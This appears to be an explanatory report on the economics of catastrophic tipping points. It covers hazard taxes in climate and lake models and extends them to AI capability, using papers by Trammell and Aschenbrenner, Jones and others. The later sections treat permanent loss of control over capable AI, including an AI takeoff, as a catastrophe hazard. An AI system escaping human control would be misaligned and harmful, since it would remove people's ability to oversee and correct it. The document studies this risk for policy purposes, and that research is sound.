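Soon after a rapid rise in the stock, the next unit is less likely to be the trigger, but only because the catastrophe may already have been triggered. The speed of the rise now matters too. If the stock had instead climbed steadily to 40 over a century, the legacy would be 22% when the stock reached that level.

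The planner stops raising the stock when the gain from one more permanent unit equals

[a/(a + ρ)] × [(1 − m)rL + mL′],

where a is the yearly chance that a triggered catastrophe arrives, m is the legacy, r is the chance that the next unit crosses an untouched threshold, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and L′ is the rise in that loss from one more unit of stock. The two terms in the second bracket resemble the two parts of the hazard premium. If nothing has been triggered, another unit adds risk, and if something has, another unit makes the aftermath worse. The factor a/(a + ρ) discounts for the delay. At 3% a year and an average delay of 50 years, it equals 0.4.

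Liski and Salanié use this condition to connect the two older kinds of model. In an ordinary hazard model, the catastrophe is certain to arrive, as if it had already been triggered, and the planner can only postpone or soften it. In a model with a hidden threshold and no delay, the legacy is always zero. The comparison isn't exact, because the arrival rate in Liski and Salanié's model is constant, whereas in most hazard models the planner can slow the catastrophe's arrival by polluting less.

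### Giving up or cutting back

A high legacy can justify either more pollution or less. It depends on whether a lower stock would soften the blow.

Suppose first that the loss is fixed at 100, as in the example with a stock of 40. The delay reduces its present value to 40, so even a planner who knows that nothing has been triggered would let the stock rise to about 45. The stock stops rising at about 50 if the legacy is 20% by then, and at about 55 if it is 40%. Cutting back can't reduce a fixed loss, so a planner who suspects that the catastrophe is already coming prefers to enjoy the benefits of emissions while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In their model of a carbon budget, a planner whose legacy exceeds a critical level never stops, and is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

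Now suppose the damage depends on how much carbon is in the air when the catastrophe strikes. Take their carbon budget with illustrative numbers, where a unit of emissions is worth 1 and each unit in the air adds 10 to the damage. With the same delay and discount rate, removing carbon is worthwhile only if the legacy exceeds 1/(0.4 × 10), or 25%. If a society jumped to 40 units within about the last 35 years, it would first remove carbon from the air. As the years pass without a catastrophe, the legacy falls, and the planner lets the stock return to 40 and holds it there. A society that made the same jump earlier would stay at 40.

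Two countries with the same preferences and the same pollution could therefore need opposite policies this year because one country's pollution is more recent. Liski and Salanié find the same pattern in a model of an epidemic that may overwhelm the health system. The best policy in that model can be an early lockdown that the government later relaxes, which they compare with the strategy of suppressing Covid-19 first and loosening restrictions afterwards.

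In such cases, part of the tax can remain after the stock stops rising, to limit the damage from a catastrophe that may be on its way. This part fades over time.

### Slow systems and noisy signals

Crépin and Nævdal (2020), in *Inertia Risk*, model a different delay, between the physical variables that people control and the hazard. According to Liski and Salanié, the stock in this model drives a slower variable, and the catastrophe happens when that variable crosses an unknown tipping point. Suppose a warming index has a hidden threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The index has safely reached 30, and today's carbon will eventually push it to 40. Even if the carbon stock stops rising now, there is a 10 in 70, or 1 in 7, chance of catastrophe before the index settles at 40 and the danger ends. The planner could avoid this risk by lowering the carbon stock before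 the index passes 30. Crépin and Nævdal note that the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is typically either zero or one in standard models, whereas in theirs it can take any value in between. It also depends on the path society took.

People may also be unable to tell whether a system has tipped. Tankov and De Angelis model this in *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, where the carbon budget is uncertain and tipping can be detected only imperfectly. They assume that people are reluctant to cut emissions before a tipping point but fear the physical risks that follow it. The best policy then alternates between strong and weak climate action, depending on how likely the public thinks it is that the threshold has been crossed.

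Liski and Salanié's planner changes direction less often, probably because the planner learns only that the catastrophe has not happened. Once pollution stops reaching new highs, that news can only be reassuring. Noisy measurements can be alarming one decade and reassuring the next, so beliefs, and the tax based on them, can swing back and forth. That would make it hard for a firm to decide whether to build a plant that will last 40 years.

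### More uncertainty, then less precaution

As Polasky and colleagues reported, precaution can first rise and then fall as the random shocks to an ecosystem grow. Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, derive this result from a model of a system like a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. Each year, part of the previous year's pollution carries over, nature and people add more, and a random shock raises or lowers the total. If the total crosses a threshold, the lake itself releases an extra load that year. The damage is reversible because the lake recovers once the total falls back below the threshold.

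Precaution here means aiming for less pollution than the manager would if they were sure which state the lake would be in. It is worthwhile only if it changes the odds of crossing the threshold. Suppose the planned total is one unit below it and the shocks follow a bell curve. The table shows the effect of aiming a tenth of a unit lower.

| Typical size of shock (standard deviation) | Chance of crossing | Fall in that chance from the cut (percentage points) |
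|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 42.1% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 46.0% | 0.4 |

The cut costs the same in every row, but it helps most when shocks are moderate. When shocks are tiny, the lake is safe without it, and when they are huge, the outcome depends on chance even with it.

Not knowing the threshold has a similar effect. If the pollution stock is 40 and the planner knows the threshold is 70, the next unit will not cross it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100, the next unit has a 1 in 60 chance of crossing it. If the range is 40 to 640, the chance is 1 in 600.

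Tsur and Zemel found that uncertainty about the threshold always makes the planner more careful. Brozović and Schlenker attribute the difference from their own result to the type of event. In Tsur and Zemel's studies, an event imposes a penalty, and more uncertainty means a higher hazard. In the lake, a large shock can also push the system back into its good state, so more uncertainty can raise or lower the odds of a switch. Brozović and Schlenker presume that an irreversible threshold would give the manager an even larger incentive to avoid crossing it.

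The published version, *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (2011), uses the result to explain why some regulators want immediate cuts until scientists know more, while others want no costly cuts until then. The two groups may agree about the goals and the science but disagree about how uncertain the threshold is. The result also means that research can raise or lower the best tax. A study that narrowed the threshold's range from 40–640 to 40–100 would make the estimated risk from a unit of pollution ten times as high.

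### Distrusting the odds

So far, the planner has treated a guess about the threshold like the known odds of a coin toss. Many people dislike a gamble more when they don't trust the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Lemoine and Traeger added it to their climate model in the working paper on tipping points and ambiguity. Their planner keeps a single estimate of the hazard but evaluates the tipping gamble with extra caution. The planner doesn't apply this caution to year-to-year swings in temperature, whose odds are known from the historical record.

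The extra caution comes from a concave function f, one that flattens as welfare rises. With V₀ for the value of the future if the climate does not tip next year, V₁ for its value if it does, and h for the hazard, the planner values the gamble at

f⁻¹[(1 − h)f(V₀) + hf(V₁)].

If f is a straight line, this is the ordinary average. The more f bends, the closer the result moves to V₁.

Suppose V₀ is 100, V₁ is 80 and f is the logarithm. An ordinary planner would pay 0.20 to cut the hazard by one percentage point, whatever its level. An ambiguity-averse planner would pay about 0.22 at a hazard of 1%, but about 0.18 at a hazard of 90%, because the loss will probably happen anyway and they would rather keep the money for when it does.

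The annual hazard in Lemoine and Traeger's climate model is small, so ambiguity aversion raises the value of avoiding a tipping point. It also makes the planner give slightly less weight to the harm a tonne would do in a world that has not tipped, which is where the planner will almost certainly be next year. This lowers another part of the tax, but by less, so the tax rises slightly overall. Lemoine and Traeger measure aversion with a number that equals 2 for a planner who treats uncertain odds like known ones, and they raise it as far as 100.

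| Possible tipping point (middle strength) | Increase in the 2015 tax from extreme ambiguity aversion | Increase in the 2050 tax |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger warming feedbacks | 6% | 12% |
| Weaker carbon sinks | 6% | 7% |

Even at 100, the near-term tax changes by less than $2 a tonne and peak warming by less than 0.2°C. The effect grows over time because a later tipping point would reduce welfare more.

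These are small effects for such an extreme attitude, but the model captures only part of the uncertainty about the odds, because its planner never has to choose between rival estimates of the hazard. If one group of scientists put the threshold between 1.5 and 3°C and another put it between 3 and 8°C, a planner who feared the worst could adopt the lower range outright, which would change the hazard the planner uses.

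### Where the odds come from

Lemoine and Traeger call distributions for the threshold "guesstimates rather than objective probabilities". They defend their own expected threshold of 2.5°C as consistent with the political goal of keeping warming below 2°C, so their hazard depends partly on a judgement policymakers had already made.

One alternative is to ask scientists. In a study published in 2009, Elmar Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 of them for probability ranges for five large changes, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and a major restructuring of the Atlantic Ocean circulation. The answers differed widely. The researchers used them to derive conservative lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes, of 16% for warming of 2 to 4°C above the 2000 level and 56% for warming of more than 4°C.

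Another way to estimate thresholds is to collect evidence from climate models, observations and the distant past. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues did this in 2022 for 16 parts of the climate system. Their best estimate of the Greenland ice sheet's threshold was 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C. Their best estimate for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation was 4°C, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C.

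The width of these ranges strongly affects the tax. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range and that warming has reached 1.5°C without crossing either one. A further 0.1°C then has a 6.7% chance of tipping the ice sheet and a 1.5% chance of tipping the circulation. If the losses were equal and immediate, the added-risk part of the tax would be more than four times as large for the ice sheet.

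But the losses would not be immediate. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that the ice sheet would take at least 1,000 years to melt, while the circulation might collapse in about 50. If we use these figures as the average delays in Liski and Salanié's factor, a discount rate of 1.5% reduces the loss from the ice sheet to about 6% of its full value and the loss from the circulation to about 57%. The tax would then be roughly twice as high for the circulation as for the ice sheet, even though the circulation's threshold is more distant. A regulator would therefore need to know the delay as well as the threshold.

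The shape of the hazard function matters too. Titton (2024), in *The Dangers of Abatement Procrastination in a Tipping Climate*, compares a physical tipping point, in which the surface reflects less sunlight as ice melts, with the random temperature jumps that economists often use to approximate one. The best policy cuts emissions faster and keeps much less carbon in the air in the long run when the tipping point is physical, while under random jumps emissions follow nearly the same path as in a model without a tipping point.

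The reason may be that the jumps are small and frequent. Titton takes the formula for them from earlier work by Hambel, Kraft and Schwartz. If its figures are annual, there is a 22% chance of a jump each year at 3°C of warming, but the jump is only about 0.09°C. Such jumps act more like extra gradual warming than like a collapse. In Titton's version with melting ice, by contrast, the same concentration of carbon dioxide, 610 parts per million, can sustain warming of either 4°C or 7.5°C.

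Together, assumptions about the hazard, the loss and people's attitude to risk can change the tax far more than ambiguity aversion did. In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015), a possible tipping point raises the optimal cost of carbon to $189 per ton of carbon (about $52 per ton of carbon dioxide), five times its value without one. The largest increase Lemoine and Traeger found for a single tipping point was about 65%.

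## What would the model say if AI capability were the pollutant?

Leading AI researchers have warned that people could permanently lose control of a very capable AI system. Like a climate tipping point, this would be abrupt and hard to reverse, and its odds would depend on what people did beforehand. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, treats loss of control as a hazard, as the environmental models treat a collapse.

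No published paper appears to apply Tsur and Zemel's hazard tax to AI capability. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) comes closest. In its model, AI use makes the whole economy more fragile, and the best tax on that use includes the resulting rise in the chance of a crisis, multiplied by the expected loss. This has the same form as the added-risk term h′(V − φ), but the danger comes from how much people rely on AI, whatever its capability. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that a Pigouvian tax on AI can't achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects. The charges calculated for capability therefore rest on an analogy and are illustrations, not published estimates.

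### Matching the terms

The table pairs each part of the pollution model with a counterpart in AI.

| Pollution model | AI counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of pollution, Q | Capability of the most advanced systems, A | Well for the risk, but capability is also useful |
| Emissions, e | Yearly advance in capability, for example from training a stronger model | Fairly well, though capability is harder to measure than carbon |
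| Decay, δ | Capability that disappears each year | Poorly, because almost none does |
| Clean energy at a constant price | Existing AI, ordinary software or people doing the same work | Poorly for tasks that only stronger AI can do |
| Hazard, h(Q) | Yearly chance of losing control | Well if merely having capable systems is dangerous |
| Post-event value, φ | Welfare after control is lost | Zero if everyone dies, otherwise unknown |

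AI capability hardly decays. A developer can withdraw a model, but people still know how to build it, and copies may survive. Stopping development is therefore less effective than stopping pollution. When a society ends all emissions, the hazard falls as the stock of pollution decays, and the catastrophe may never happen. If capability did not decay at all, the hazard would stay constant after development stopped, and the catastrophe would be certain in the long run unless something else reduced the danger.

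Capability is also the source of the benefit. A power station delivers its energy in the year it burns the fuel, and the carbon it leaves in the air is of no use to anyone. A new AI capability stays useful for as long as people have it. The developer collects part of that benefit from customers, and a Pigouvian tax has to correct only for effects that the developer ignores. If b′ is the yearly welfare from one more unit of capability that the developer can't charge for, and ordinary damage is zero, the general tax formula becomes

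τ = [h′(V − φ) + h(−φ′) − b′] / [u′(ρ + h + δ)].

This formula doesn't guarantee a positive tax. Carbon dioxide can't help anyone avoid a climate catastrophe, but a more capable AI system might help researchers learn how to control AI, or help prevent a pandemic. The marginal hazard h′ would then be smaller than it looks, or even negative.

In Tsur and Zemel's numerical economy, the tax did not raise the price of energy, because clean energy made up for the reduction in polluting energy. If no other tool can do what a stronger AI system would do, a tax on capability makes some work more expensive or leaves it undone. Making the same system safer may be a closer counterpart to clean energy, since it reduces the danger and keeps most of the benefit.

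### Three kinds of hazard

The pollution models differ on whether danger comes from the level of the pollution stock or from increases in it. The same question arises for AI, and the optimal tax depends heavily on the answer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* both distinguish a state hazard from a step hazard. The state hazard is the danger of having systems of a given capability in the world. It accumulates month by month because a system used for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Tsur and Zemel's model has this kind of hazard.

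The step hazard is the danger of making an advance, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The world faces it once per advance, and it ends when the advances stop. It resembles the hidden threshold, except that each safe step towards a threshold makes the next one riskier, while an AI developer that learned from each safe step might find the next one less risky.

The danger might also depend on how fast capability advances, perhaps because developers have to assess several unfamiliar systems at once. No standard climate model matches this hazard exactly. The closest are the models with delays by Liski and Salanié and by Crépin and Nævdal, in which a rapid rise leaves a society less time to find out whether it has already gone too far, or to turn back.

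*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) covers all these cases with one formula. If v is the speed of advance and the safety policy is fixed, the hazard rate is proportional to v^ζ. Advancing by one unit of capability takes 1/v years, so the hazard per unit is proportional to v^(ζ−1). A state hazard has ζ = 0 and a step hazard has ζ = 1. When ζ is above 1, the hazard per unit rises with speed. As an illustration, suppose that AI has to advance by 10 units, and that the hazard at a speed of one unit a year is 1% a year.

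| Speed (units a year) | Years taken | Chance of catastrophe, state hazard | Step hazard | Speed hazard (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 18% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% |

Halving the speed nearly doubles the risk in one column and nearly halves it in another. AI may pose all three hazards at once, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

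### What one advance would cost

To calculate a charge from these hazards, a planner needs to value the future that a catastrophe would destroy. Klenow and colleagues, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, estimate that in 2019 a year of life in the United States was worth about five times annual consumption per person. If that held worldwide, a doomsday event would destroy 5C of value for every year lost, where C is annual world consumption. Tsur and Zemel chose a welfare function that makes this ratio one in their example.

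With a discount rate of 2%, an existing hazard of 0.1% a year and no decay, the future is worth 5C/0.021, or about 238 years of world consumption. An advance that carries a single 0.0001 chance of catastrophe causes an expected loss of 0.0001 times that, or about 0.024C. If the advance instead adds 0.0001 a year to the hazard permanently, the same expected loss recurs every year. Dividing by 0.021 again gives a total of about 1.13C, which is 48 times as much.

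The dollar amounts in the table scale with world consumption, which was about $72.5 trillion in 2022, according to the World Bank figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. Every input is illustrative.

| What the advance does | Charge at a discount rate of 2% | Charge at a discount rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Carries a single 0.0001 chance | 0.024C ($1.7 trillion) | 0.083C ($6 trillion) |
| Adds 0.0001 a year, fading by 10% a year | 0.20C ($14 trillion) | 0.79C ($57 trillion) |
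| Adds 0.0001 a year for good | 1.13C ($82 trillion) | 13.9C ($1,007 trillion) |

The middle row covers a case that the term-by-term mapping leaves out. Although capability may not decay, the danger from a given capability can fall if researchers learn to control it. Safety research then has an effect like that of natural decay on carbon. If it removes a tenth of the added hazard each year, the charge falls by more than four fifths at either discount rate.

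Nobody could pay a charge larger than a year of the world's consumption, so the bottom row is better read as a test of whether an advance is worth making. At a discount rate of 2%, an advance that permanently raises the annual risk of catastrophe by 0.0001 is worth making only if it also permanently raises world consumption by at least 2.4%. At 0.5%, the required gain is 8.3%. The discount rate matters far less if the advance carries a one-time risk of 0.0001. A permanent gain of 0.05% is then enough at either rate, because the planner discounts the gain and the future at risk in the same way.

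The charges also assume that the advance would otherwise never happen. If a rival would make the same advance a year later, the developer that goes first adds only one extra year of hazard, which at the 2% rate costs 0.024C instead of 1.13C. If the hazard is a one-time risk that somebody will take anyway, taking it a year early costs only about 0.0005C.

### The argument that slowing down adds risk

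A hazard tax on capability would slow AI down, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to doubt that this would make the world safer. Trammell is an economist at Stanford University, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who had already made the argument in his own 2020 draft. They presented their joint paper in January 2025 at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association and its sister societies, in a session on policy for transformative AI.

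Their simplest model has only a state hazard, which depends on the level of technology. Technology passes through every level in turn, so the total risk is the hazard at each level times the years spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster progress can't make long-run survival less likely. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough, faster progress makes survival more likely.

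Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because the society then faces the hazard of its current technology forever. Returning to older technology is little better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

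This reasoning gives no grounds for expecting the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. The hazard can then rise at first and later decline, even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. They call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. The hazard declines because richer people will give up more consumption for safety, which is also why the tax rose in Tsur and Zemel's growing economy.

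In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and rises for about 25 years before it declines. In the long run, the hazard falls by 0.4% a year. Technology would then allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but the planner limits that growth to 0.8% and spends the rest on safety. Civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving for good. A 10-year jump in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

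The gain is small because the jump skips only ten years at a hazard of about 0.1%. It would be larger if the world were in a more dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their parameters partly to make the illustration clear, so the simulation shows how the mechanism works but provides little evidence about the actual odds.

### The conditions it needs

The result requires η, the elasticity of marginal utility, to exceed one. Otherwise the hazard doesn't fall fast enough for civilization to survive forever, and faster growth can make the catastrophe happen sooner.

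Another difference is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether a catastrophe ever happens, while the planner who sets a hazard tax maximises discounted welfare. Suppose a society faces a 0.01% risk of catastrophe each year. If it stayed there, a catastrophe would be certain eventually, but the average wait would be 10,000 years. Suppose it could instead switch quickly to a perfectly safe technology, with a 50% chance of catastrophe on the way. Switching gives it a better chance of surviving for ever, but a planner who discounts at 2% a year would refuse unless life afterwards were about twice as good as before. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly worried that speeding up makes less sense if today's risk is low and the future peak in risk is high enough.

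The argument concerns a case where every technology that affects the hazard speeds up together, but a race in AI speeds up only one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of such selective development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

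Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is no argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. In their model, growth reduces risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article about their paper, goes further than the paper does when it concludes that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all.

That depends on governments regulating well. The philosopher David Thorstad responded to the 2020 draft by objecting that real policy may fall short of the best policy, according to a published summary of his paper. He also doubted that more safety work would be enough to contain the risks, and argued that the worst of them come from technology, rather than from consumption as in the draft. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model, in which technology raises the hazard directly, addresses his criticism.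 The model doesn't address his point about real policy, and they concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

With a step hazard and no policy response, total risk depends only on how far technology goes, as in the models of the economist Charles Jones, so the argument for speed disappears and stopping is the safest course. A good policy response can restore some of that argument. With the simulation's parameters, once the planner has begun to spend on safety, going faster reduces total risk unless the hazard rises faster than the fifth power of the speed.

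That threshold is very high, and it comes from an assumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say exaggerates the effect. In their model, a safety measure protects against every risky experiment under way, so running two experiments at once requires one period of sacrifice instead of the two needed to run them in sequence. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, but safety equipment does not, because each laboratory needs its own. Testing AI models seems more like the equipment, since examining one model does not show that another is safe.

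In the current version of their paper, revised in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the more moderate claim that the risk-minimizing rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, that rate is finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive" (quoted from the revision in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter). For example, suppose the state hazard is 0.25% a year and the speed hazard is 1% a year at a speed of one unit of capability a year, rising with the square of the speed. Each unit of capability then adds 1.25 percentage points of hazard at a speed of either one unit or a quarter of a unit a year. The safest speed is half a unit a year, at which each unit adds one point, so a developer moving at one unit a year should slow to half that speed but no further.

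### When safety work needs time

The strongest case for slowing down is that safety may improve with time, however fast capability grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which the hazard is A × x, where A is technology and x is an index of danger that falls as (1 + t)^−2 because safety tools and policies improve with time t. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the accumulated hazard over all time is 2, so the chance of surviving is 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the accumulated hazard is infinite and survival is impossible. Acceleration is purely harmful in this example because it brings dangerous technology forward without speeding up the defences.

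*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* builds this into a model of an AI takeoff, the short period in which AI would come to outperform the best human experts. Safety knowledge grows at a constant monthly rate for a fixed share of effort. During a pause in capability, the step hazard stops, while the state hazard continues at the frozen capability level and falls as safety knowledge grows. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 75%, the figure given by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Half of the accumulated hazard comes from state hazard and half from step hazard.

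A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 1.39. Halving the speed would double the state part and leave the step part unchanged, so without any extra safety knowledge the total would rise to 2.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%. Researchers would have to use the extra time to cut the hazard by a third on average to bring the chance back to 75%. If they cut it by half, the chance would fall to 65%.

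The timing of a slowdown also matters because, in the model, three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the advance, which takes three months at full speed. Pausing before that stretch would let researchers learn while the state hazard was still fairly low, whereas pausing in the middle of it would expose the world to dangerous systems for longer.

### When the charge becomes a subsidy

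A dangerous advance can still warrant a subsidy. At a discount rate of 2%, the expected loss from a permanent 0.0001 rise in the annual hazard equals 2.4% of world consumption a year. If the advance also gives other people benefits worth that much a year that the developer can't charge for, the right charge is zero, and larger benefits justify a subsidy. An advance that permanently lowers the annual hazard by 0.0001 would warrant a subsidy of 1.13C for that reason alone.

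The case is harder if an advance leaves today's hazard unchanged but brings safety nearer. Suppose the world faces a 1% annual hazard for the next 20 years and none afterwards, again with a discount rate of 2% and 5C of value a year. If the danger ends only when AI is capable enough to help people control its successors, an advance that brings that moment a year closer is worth about 1.4C, so the planner would subsidise it. The planner would charge for the advance instead if making it carried more than about a 0.65% chance of catastrophe.

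Now suppose safety researchers need 20 years to end the danger, however capable AI becomes. The advance then doesn't end the danger any sooner. If it adds 0.0001 a year to the hazard over those 20 years, the planner should charge about 0.34C for it. The best policy therefore depends on whether capability or time ends the danger, which is even harder to measure than the marginal hazard.

The planner can also pay for safety directly. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. At the values used here, a cut of that size is worth about $17 trillion, roughly 40 times its cost. The 1.85% comes from educated guesses by the philosopher Toby Ord and covers pandemics and other dangers as well as AI.

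## What do economic models of AI with catastrophe risk recommend?

The charges on AI capability worked out above rest on an analogy with pollution. Economists have also modelled AI catastrophes directly, but most of them ask whether a society should use a dangerous technology at all, how much to spend on making it safer, and how quickly it should spread, rather than what the best tax would be.

### Trading growth for a chance of extinction

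The simplest model comes from Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones, an economist at Stanford University, supposes that consumption per person grows by 10% a year while society uses advanced AI, and that each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. After that, consumption stays at its new level forever and the risk falls to zero, so the danger is a step hazard.

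With g for the growth rate and h for the yearly chance of extinction, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

h × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. One more year of AI then costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and adds 10%, so society should start. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Society should stop when v reaches g/h, which is 10.

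The rise in consumption needed to lift v from 6 to 10 depends on η, the elasticity of marginal utility. At η = 1, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption relative to today, so consumption has to rise by a factor of about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. At η = 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

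| η | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/h is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of η. At η = 1, doubling the hazard therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Nobody knows the true hazard, and Jones says that both figures are "completely made up".

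The evidence on η favours caution. When η exceeds one, people should spend a growing share of their income on staying alive as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* cites Jones's earlier finding that health's share of spending has risen dramatically.

People with different incomes would also disagree about how large a hazard to accept, though everyone would face the same one. At η = 2, someone with average American consumption would accept a hazard of at most 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth. Someone with half that consumption would accept up to 4%, because extra income is worth more to them and a year of life is worth less in money.

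### A single gamble

Society may not be able to choose how much risk to take each year. In a second model, Jones considers a technology that either kills everyone at the start or succeeds, and he looks for the highest chance of extinction at which a planner would still go ahead. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If AI succeeds, consumption grows by 10% a year.

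The 4.9% cut-off for η = 2 comes from comparing discounted welfare with and without AI. A person's yearly welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and starts at 1. Society's total welfare is discounted at 2% a year, after allowing for births and deaths, so the constant 7 is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, the term 1/c shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows, so it subtracts 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, which leaves 325. With AI, it shrinks by 10% a year and subtracts only 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The planner takes the gamble if the chance of survival times 341.7 exceeds 325, which allows a risk of up to 4.9%.

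Even infinite consumption could only remove the subtracted term, which would raise the total to 350 and make the cut-off 7.1%. When η is above one, welfare has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
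| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

### Why longer lives change the answer

The last two columns cover the case where AI also leads to medical advances that halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. At η = 2, this raises the cut-off from 4.9% to 29%.

In the calculation, fewer deaths mean that more people are alive in every later year, so the discount rate on total welfare falls from 2% to 1.5%. This raises the value of the constant 7 from 350 to 467, a gain of 117 units. Faster growth could only reduce the 25 units that society loses by not being infinitely rich. Jones writes that mortality and extinction are "in the same units" because both are measured in years of life, so diminishing returns to consumption do not affect the tradeoff between them.

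Part of this gain comes from counting a larger population as better. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births is fixed and lifespans double, which eventually doubles the population. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and they would set a lower cut-off.

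Longer lives also affect whether to delay AI. Jones leaves out safety research but says delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* summarizes his paper and adds calculations that include the option of a pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, its author found that pauses were worthwhile in some cases.

Suppose the risk is 4% today and ten years of safety research would cut it to 2%. At η = 2 and without medical gains, welfare is 325 if society never uses AI, 328 if it uses AI now and about 330.6 if it waits ten years. Waiting nearly doubles the gain from AI. If AI would also halve mortality, waiting lowers welfare from about 440 to 424, because people who die during the pause miss the medical advances.

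### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes it as given that people will build advanced AI. A single chance of extinction, 1% in his main case, arrives after ten years, and society can spend part of its income during those years to reduce it. If s is the share of income spent, the best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (remaining risk) × (value of life).

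Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk from a 1% rise in spending. The value of life is what the average person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which is 180 times annual consumption per person. Even if 1% more spending cut the risk by only 0.01%, the right side would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

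Jones's full calibration gives much larger numbers. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He lowers the value of life to 135 years of consumption because the average person will have fewer years left when the danger arrives, and discounting reduces it to about 122. Removing the avoidable 0.5 percentage points of risk is then worth about 61% of a year's GDP. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

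| Change from the main case | Spending, % of GDP a year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
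| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

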